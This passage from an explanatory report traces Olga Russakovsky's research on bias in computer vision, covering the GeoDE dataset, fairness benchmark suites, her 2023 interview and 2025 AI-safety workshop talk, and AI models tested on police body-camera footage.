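By January 2021 the talk also covered a way to generate the missing pictures. If most people with hats in a dataset also wear glasses, a model may treat glasses as a sign of a hat. Russakovsky and colleagues used an image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a face, and worked out which changes to the numbers add or remove glasses without changing the hat score. They then paired each generated face with a version that had glasses added or removed, so that hats and glasses were no longer linked in the generated data. In tests on 26 face attributes, this beat ordinary training on all three of their fairness measures, but domain-independent training was still better where the skew was high. According to the slides, the generated pictures might introduce other correlations.

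Most of these methods work only if someone has identified the group and labelled it in the training images. Wang and colleagues leave three questions to future work: what happens when gender is not binary, when nobody has noticed the unwanted link, and when someone uses the predictions to make decisions.

### Paying for pictures from around the world

*GeoDE* addresses the first cause of bias, the data, and the complaint about consent from ImageNet's critics. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph ordinary things such as stoves, dustbins and front doors, instead of taking pictures from the web. The dataset has 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread about evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The photographers gave permission for this use and had instructions to keep people out of the frame. According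 to Princeton Engineering, the aim is to counterbalance image sets that rely heavily on pictures from North America and Western Europe.

The team first used the pictures to test CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that matches images with text. It recognised 85.8 percent of the European objects and 78.7 percent of the African ones. The gap was far larger for some objects, such as stoves, of which CLIP recognised 95 percent from the Americas and 67 percent from East Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region was further from the average than chance would explain, and this held for 21 of them under a stricter test. Because CLIP dates from 2021, these figures don't show how large the gaps are in the vision-language models of 2026.

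Next, the team trained one classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures and a second on a set of the same size in which GeoDE pictures replaced most of the ImageNet ones. Average accuracy on GeoDE's test pictures rose from 66.9 to 87.8 percent, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. Part of that gain may come from training and testing on pictures taken under the same instructions. Dollar Street, a separate collection of household photographs from 63 countries, is a fairer test, and accuracy on it rose from 60 to 69 percent. It improved for most kinds of object but fell from 76 to 68 percent for dustbins and from 89 to 85 for stoves.

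This is good evidence that where the pictures come from matters, and that a small dataset can help. GeoDE cost $1.08 a picture, or about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 14 million pictures, would cost about $15 million. GeoDE's regions are also broad. Most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, where the company that recruited the photographers already had people. And because GeoDE has no pictures of people, it can't correct how datasets portray them.

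### Measuring fairness without a winner

A method that does best on one dataset and second best on another is hard to place in a single ranking. In *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) argue against using leaderboards to evaluate fairness. A leaderboard ranks models by their score on a benchmark, a standard test, and so encourages developers to aim for the "most fair" model. Wang et al. call this "an inherently impossible task" because different applications raise different considerations.

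In the face results, oversampling had the highest score but pushed its predictions furthest from the proportions in the data. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the skew was a flaw in the data or an accurate reflection of the people the model will be used on. Angelina Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky want to keep the tests and drop the ranking. A team would run a curated set of benchmarks covering many possible harms, then weigh the results for its own use. They are arguing for a practice, and much of the research needed to build such suites has yet to be done. A suite also makes it easier for a company to publish only the results it likes, whereas a leaderboard requires everyone to report the same measure.

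### What the talk titles show

Russakovsky's curriculum vitae, which runs to the end of 2024, gives a rough history of how she presented this work:

| Period | Main title or theme |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | "Fairness in computer vision" |
| June 2019 | Strategies for mitigating social bias |
| October 2019 to April 2021 | "Fairness in visual recognition" |
| May 2021 to September 2022 | The same, with "Redesigning the Datasets, Improving the Models and Diversifying the AI Leadership" |
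| October 2022 to December 2023 | "Trustworthy (and trusted) computer vision" |
| April and September 2024 | "Fairness in Visual Recognition: The importance of the human perspective in computer vision" |

The 2021 subtitle gives nearly the same three causes as the interview, with a remedy for each. Princeton University's *CITP Seminar*, an abstract for one of these talks, adds better evaluation metrics to the list. It also distinguishes two kinds of bias: unwanted links between a person's characteristics and a model's predictions, and unequal error rates between groups.

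In October 2022, Russakovsky began presenting fairness as one part of a larger subject. She gave six workshop talks in two days at ECCV, a European computer vision conference, all under the "Trustworthy" title, with subtitles on fairness, transparency, benchmarking and evaluation. Her 2024 emphasis on the human perspective recalls "The Human Side of Computer Vision", her usual title before she began giving talks on fairness.

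A talk's title shows what the speaker chose to advertise and when, but not what she argued. She may reuse old slides under a new title, or choose a title to fit the workshop. Podcast descriptions are also weak evidence. CHAI's *Listen to The Robot Brains, Pieter Abbeel’s New Podcast* (2021) and Generative Now's *Dr. Olga Russakovsky* (2024) confirm that Russakovsky discussed data and bias on two shows, but the publishers wrote the summaries, so they are no guide to her opinions.

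The slides are better evidence of how far she took up Gebru's point, and they reflect it only in part. The January 2021 version recommends Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, two books that treat biased technology as a product of racism in society. The August 2020 version lists the "implication of including people categories in a dataset" as an unsettled matter, which is close to the question of whether a task should exist. But both talks are mainly about how to adjust the design of AI, and neither has a slide on when to refuse to build a system or who should control it.

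The 2024 paper on benchmarks comes a little closer, since it makes fairness depend on the application, but it leaves open who decides whether an application is acceptable. In May 2024 Russakovsky told Princeton Engineering that researchers "have to really engage with these social questions as we're building our models", whereas Gebru wanted them to ask some of those questions before they started building.

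## Fairness, AI safety and police video, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, TIME published an interview with Russakovsky by Charter, a media company that covers the workplace. It was prompted by a New York Times list of twelve people behind modern AI that included no women, not even Fei-Fei Li. Charter asked Russakovsky why the field lacked diversity. She also touched on two fears that public debate had turned to that year, that AI would take jobs and that it might end humanity.

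She named familiar causes, such as unequal access, too few role models and implicit bias in hiring. She also named fear, a cause she thought set AI apart from the rest of computer science. Students hear about job losses and "Hollywood killer robots". Those who see nobody like themselves in the field already have to fight their way in, and she asked why they would bother if AI is going to "take away jobs and kill us all".

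In the interview, she uses those last words to describe how AI looks to a teenager deciding what to study. Out of context, they could be mistaken for a forecast, or for mockery of people who make one. Her argument doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

Her suggestion in 2023 that fear of AI helps keep under-represented students out of the field extends her 2016 complaint that students see too narrow a picture of AI. She wanted to show them a better one, and said that AI4ALL talks to its students about uses in climate, mental health, poverty and disaster relief. She offered no evidence that fear deters under-represented students more than others, and it may even attract some who want to prevent harm. She presented fear as only part of the explanation, and it can be no more than that, because women were already scarce in the field during her years at Stanford, well before 2023. She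 was similarly careful about a 2015 study in Science, which found that women and Black people are underrepresented in academic fields whose members prize innate talent. She guessed that people in AI prize it highly too, but did not know whether anyone had measured this.

### Her position on catastrophic risk

The interview does not make clear whether Russakovsky thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's page displays several dozen prominent signatories selected from a longer list. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russakovsky's Princeton colleague Jaime Fernández Fisac, but Russakovsky is not among those displayed.

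A brief search found no comment by Russakovsky on human extinction, loss of control over AI or AI regulation. The search did not check the signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training or of the 2025 statement on superintelligence. A missing signature would not show whether she agreed, because researchers leave such statements unsigned for many reasons, including not being asked.

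### "Data, models, society"

Fourteen months after the interview, on 26 February 2025, Russakovsky spoke at an invitation-only workshop on AI safety at the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop was for grant holders in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme set up by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the organisers also wanted to broaden the programme to include themes from the wider study of AI safety.

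Most of the grant holders came from control theory and related fields, where researchers try to prove that a machine such as a drone will stay within set limits. Russakovsky had a 25-minute slot between a talk on verifying neural networks that steer machines and one on measuring the uncertainty of predictions.

Russakovsky's slides, *Data, models, society*, start with a timeline. Around 2000, researchers worked mainly on models and tested them on small early benchmarks. ImageNet and deep learning then made data "a first-class citizen". In the last stage, researchers study data, models and society together. She wrote "Claim: now is the moment of transition" beside this stage.

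Her first reason is that people put pictures on the internet for others to look at, so the pictures show only a particular slice of the world. A birthday cake is much more likely to appear online than a blocked sink. According to the slides, laws on privacy and access also increasingly matter, and researchers need other sources of data, perhaps urgently, such as photographers and robots. One of her examples is GeoDE, for which her team paid photographers to take pictures of household objects.

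Developers now also build models that deal with people directly. Russakovsky's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Human raters compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to give answers this program scores highly. The raters' preferences become part of the training target, so it matters who the raters are.

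This makes models harder to evaluate. Whether a photograph contains a strawberry has a definite answer, but the quality of a chatbot's advice depends on who asked and what they did next. Russakovsky thinks evaluation calls for, and perhaps even requires, help from cognitive science and sociology. She also separates trustworthiness from trust. People may distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't, and engineering alone can only address trustworthiness. She thinks students increasingly need both engineering knowledge that circulates mainly among insiders and more of the humanities and social sciences, and that these needs compete for the same years of training.

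The first half of the timeline is good history, but the second half reads more like a recommendation, since the slides include no criteria for judging whether the field had made the transition. Gebru, Crawford and others had been demanding something like it since at least 2019, so "now" is rather late as a date for when the need arose. It makes more sense as a date for when mainstream researchers began to accept the need. Russakovsky seems to have been tentative about the claim, and she asked the audience what she had got wrong.

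The last slide has a line about looking forward to discussing all this "in the context of AI safety" but no definition of the term. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), concludes that no single concise definition exists. Some participants took safety to mean that a system stays within limits, such as a car never breaking the speed limit, and others took it to mean that a system withstands deliberate attack. More abstract suggestions included "avoiding catastrophic failures".

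The definition of safety closest to Russakovsky's slides concerns the people who deal with a system. By that standard, a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. A program that guesses from a person's gender whether they are typing would be unsafe, even on data where the stereotype makes it more accurate. The report does not record who proposed each definition, so this one may not be hers.

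The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could do harm in the home of someone who needs care. The report recommends making safety a main goal of design from the start, and argues that government should pay for the research because companies find safety hard to sell. Academics who depend on government grants stand to benefit from that conclusion, though it may still be right.

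### Testing AI on police body-camera video

The slides list work on using AI "to study society", led by the doctoral student Jihoon Chung, as "coming soon". This was probably *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI models that analyse police body-camera video. Russakovsky is the last of its eight authors, who also include social scientists who study policing. The team posted the paper in July 2026 and was due to present it at ECCV in Malmö on 10 September.

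According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026), the team built the benchmark from 185 hours of publicly available video from police in Washington, D.C., California, Illinois and Texas. Thirty-three students watched clips lasting one second, ten seconds or a minute and noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The team then tested 12 AI models on classifying the clips and answering multiple-choice questions about them.

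The most accurate models correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77 percent of the time, and the least accurate 11 percent. The article's opening claim that models miss basic details in one out of four cases is true only of the best ones.

Even the 77 percent figure may overstate how well the models handle the events that matter most. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues report that the best models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, still had trouble recognising a drawn weapon. If officers drew a weapon in one clip out of a hundred (an invented figure), a program that always answered "no weapon" would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every drawn weapon.

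Russakovsky attributes this to training on video that is staged, well lit and clear, whereas body-camera footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. This is dataset bias again, but in the camera and lighting conditions rather than in social groups. Her explanation is likely, but some footage may also be hard for anyone to interpret, because an officer's arm or a crowd can hide a weapon from human viewers too. Training a model on body-camera footage and measuring its improvement would help separate the two explanations.

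The results also date quickly. Princeton Engineering names Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 4.1, Llama-VID and Qwen 2.5VL, all from 2025 or earlier. Results from these models can't support the article's statement that current models have not substantially improved at this kind of video.

Mustafa and Husain (2026) provide better evidence on newer models. In *From Weapons to Events*, they used 27 British police recordings, 118 minutes in total, to test Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other 2026 models and their own system, which uses GPT-5. Each system had to list the events in a recording, such as a handcuffing or a roadside search, and say when each one happened. The best score was 63.1 out of 100 on a measure that falls both when a system misses events and when it reports false ones. Mustafa and Husain's own system led on most measures, but 13.6 percent of the events it reported were not supported by the recording.

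These scores are not comparable with EgoPolice's 77 percent, because finding and timing an event is harder than identifying what happens in a short clip. The study also uses few recordings, and they over-represent severe and high-profile incidents. But it suggests that the problem persists in models newer than those Russakovsky's team tested.

### How much reviewing time could AI save?

Russakovsky is more hopeful about using AI to find the footage that people should watch. She told Princeton Engineering that "AI can reduce by a hundredfold and more" the time it takes to review the footage. In the article's paraphrase, she added that an ideal system would always have a person check the model's output and would combine the video with other sources, such as police reports.

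The article gives no measurement to support the hundredfold figure, which would be hard to achieve. Suppose a department has 10,000 clips, 100 of which show a drawn weapon. A model finds 95 of those but also mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 clips. A reviewer then has to watch 590 clips, about a seventeenth of the total. With that false-alarm rate, the saving can't exceed twentyfold, however rare weapons are. A hundredfold saving would require a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, or the reviewer would have to skip some flagged clips and miss more of the weapons.

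Human review solves only part of this. A reviewer who checks the 590 flagged clips can throw out the false alarms but won't see the five weapons the model missed. Reviewers would also have to watch a random sample of the unflagged clips to estimate how much the model was missing.

Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95 percent accuracy would not be good enough for real-world use. His co-author Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez worried that people would lose trust in a system that failed one time in twenty. Their standard seems right for a program whose output goes straight into an official record, but it may be too strict for a filter, because without one the footage usually goes unwatched. Brandon Stewart, a sociologist on the team, said that people go through the footage only after extreme events, and most departments delete recordings after 90 days unless an investigation needs them. Stewart,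 too, thought that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini were not yet good enough for police departments.

### The New York study of police speech

Another group of researchers has measured what such a filter can do with speech instead of pictures. In 2013 a federal court found that the New York Police Department's practice of stopping and frisking people was unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Writing in Vital City, a New York policy journal, the researchers say the monitor can review only a couple of thousand of the nearly five million videos officers record each year. Even cutting the viewing a hundredfold would leave the equivalent of about 50,000 videos to watch.

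*What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026), a court-approved study, used speech-recognition software to transcribe body-camera audio and trained models to classify each encounter from its language. New York law distinguishes lower-level encounters, such as a request for information, from stops, which require reasonable suspicion. The models told the two apart with about 72 to 91 percent accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026).

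That range includes EgoPolice's best score, but the tasks have little in common. The New York models sorted transcripts into legal categories and were not used to detect guns or handcuffs. Speech may be better evidence than images for this purpose, since whether an encounter is a stop depends largely on whether the person feels free to leave.

Reviewers who watched a quarter of the usual footage, chosen by the models, could find over half of the undocumented stops that earlier manual audits had identified. A random quarter would contain about a quarter of them. This result is more useful for judging Russakovsky's claim, because it shows that the models roughly doubled what a reviewer finds per hour. That gain is valuable to a monitor with so little time, but it is far less than a hundredfold.

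### Do the tools work equally well for everyone?

Mustafa and Husain could not test whether the models in EgoPolice make more mistakes about some groups of people than others, because their annotators did not record anyone's apparent race, gender or age. A model might, for instance, be more likely to report wrongly that someone is running away if he is a Black man. A comparison between groups is an obvious step after a decade of research on fairness in computer vision, but neither the paper's abstract nor Princeton Engineering's article mentions one.

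Voigt and colleagues compared how police officers spoke to civilians of different racial groups. Officers used more commands, casual language and profanity with Black and Hispanic civilians than with white civilians, and their low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people sounded more like stops. These differences don't show whether the software was equally accurate for each group.

Errors in the software could still distort such a comparison. Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) reports that AI transcripts of body-camera footage often attribute words to the wrong speaker. In the British test, Mustafa and Husain's own system misattributed 27.7 percent of utterances. If a program attributes civilians' swearing to officers more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, it could create a disparity or hide one.

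EgoPolice raises the same question of consent that critics raised about ImageNet. Its videos are already public, but the people being handcuffed in them did not agree to appear in a dataset, and neither did the people in ImageNet's holiday photographs. The case for using the police footage is stronger, since body cameras exist partly so that the public can hold officers to account. How far AI serves that purpose depends on who runs it. A program that recognises drawn weapons and fleeing civilians could help a court monitor check on officers or help a police department build cases against the civilians. Gonzalez Saez-Diez told Princeton Engineering that working out who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one". Police departments already use specialised AI products to detect facial expressions, body movement and use of force, but the Princeton team did not test any of these products.
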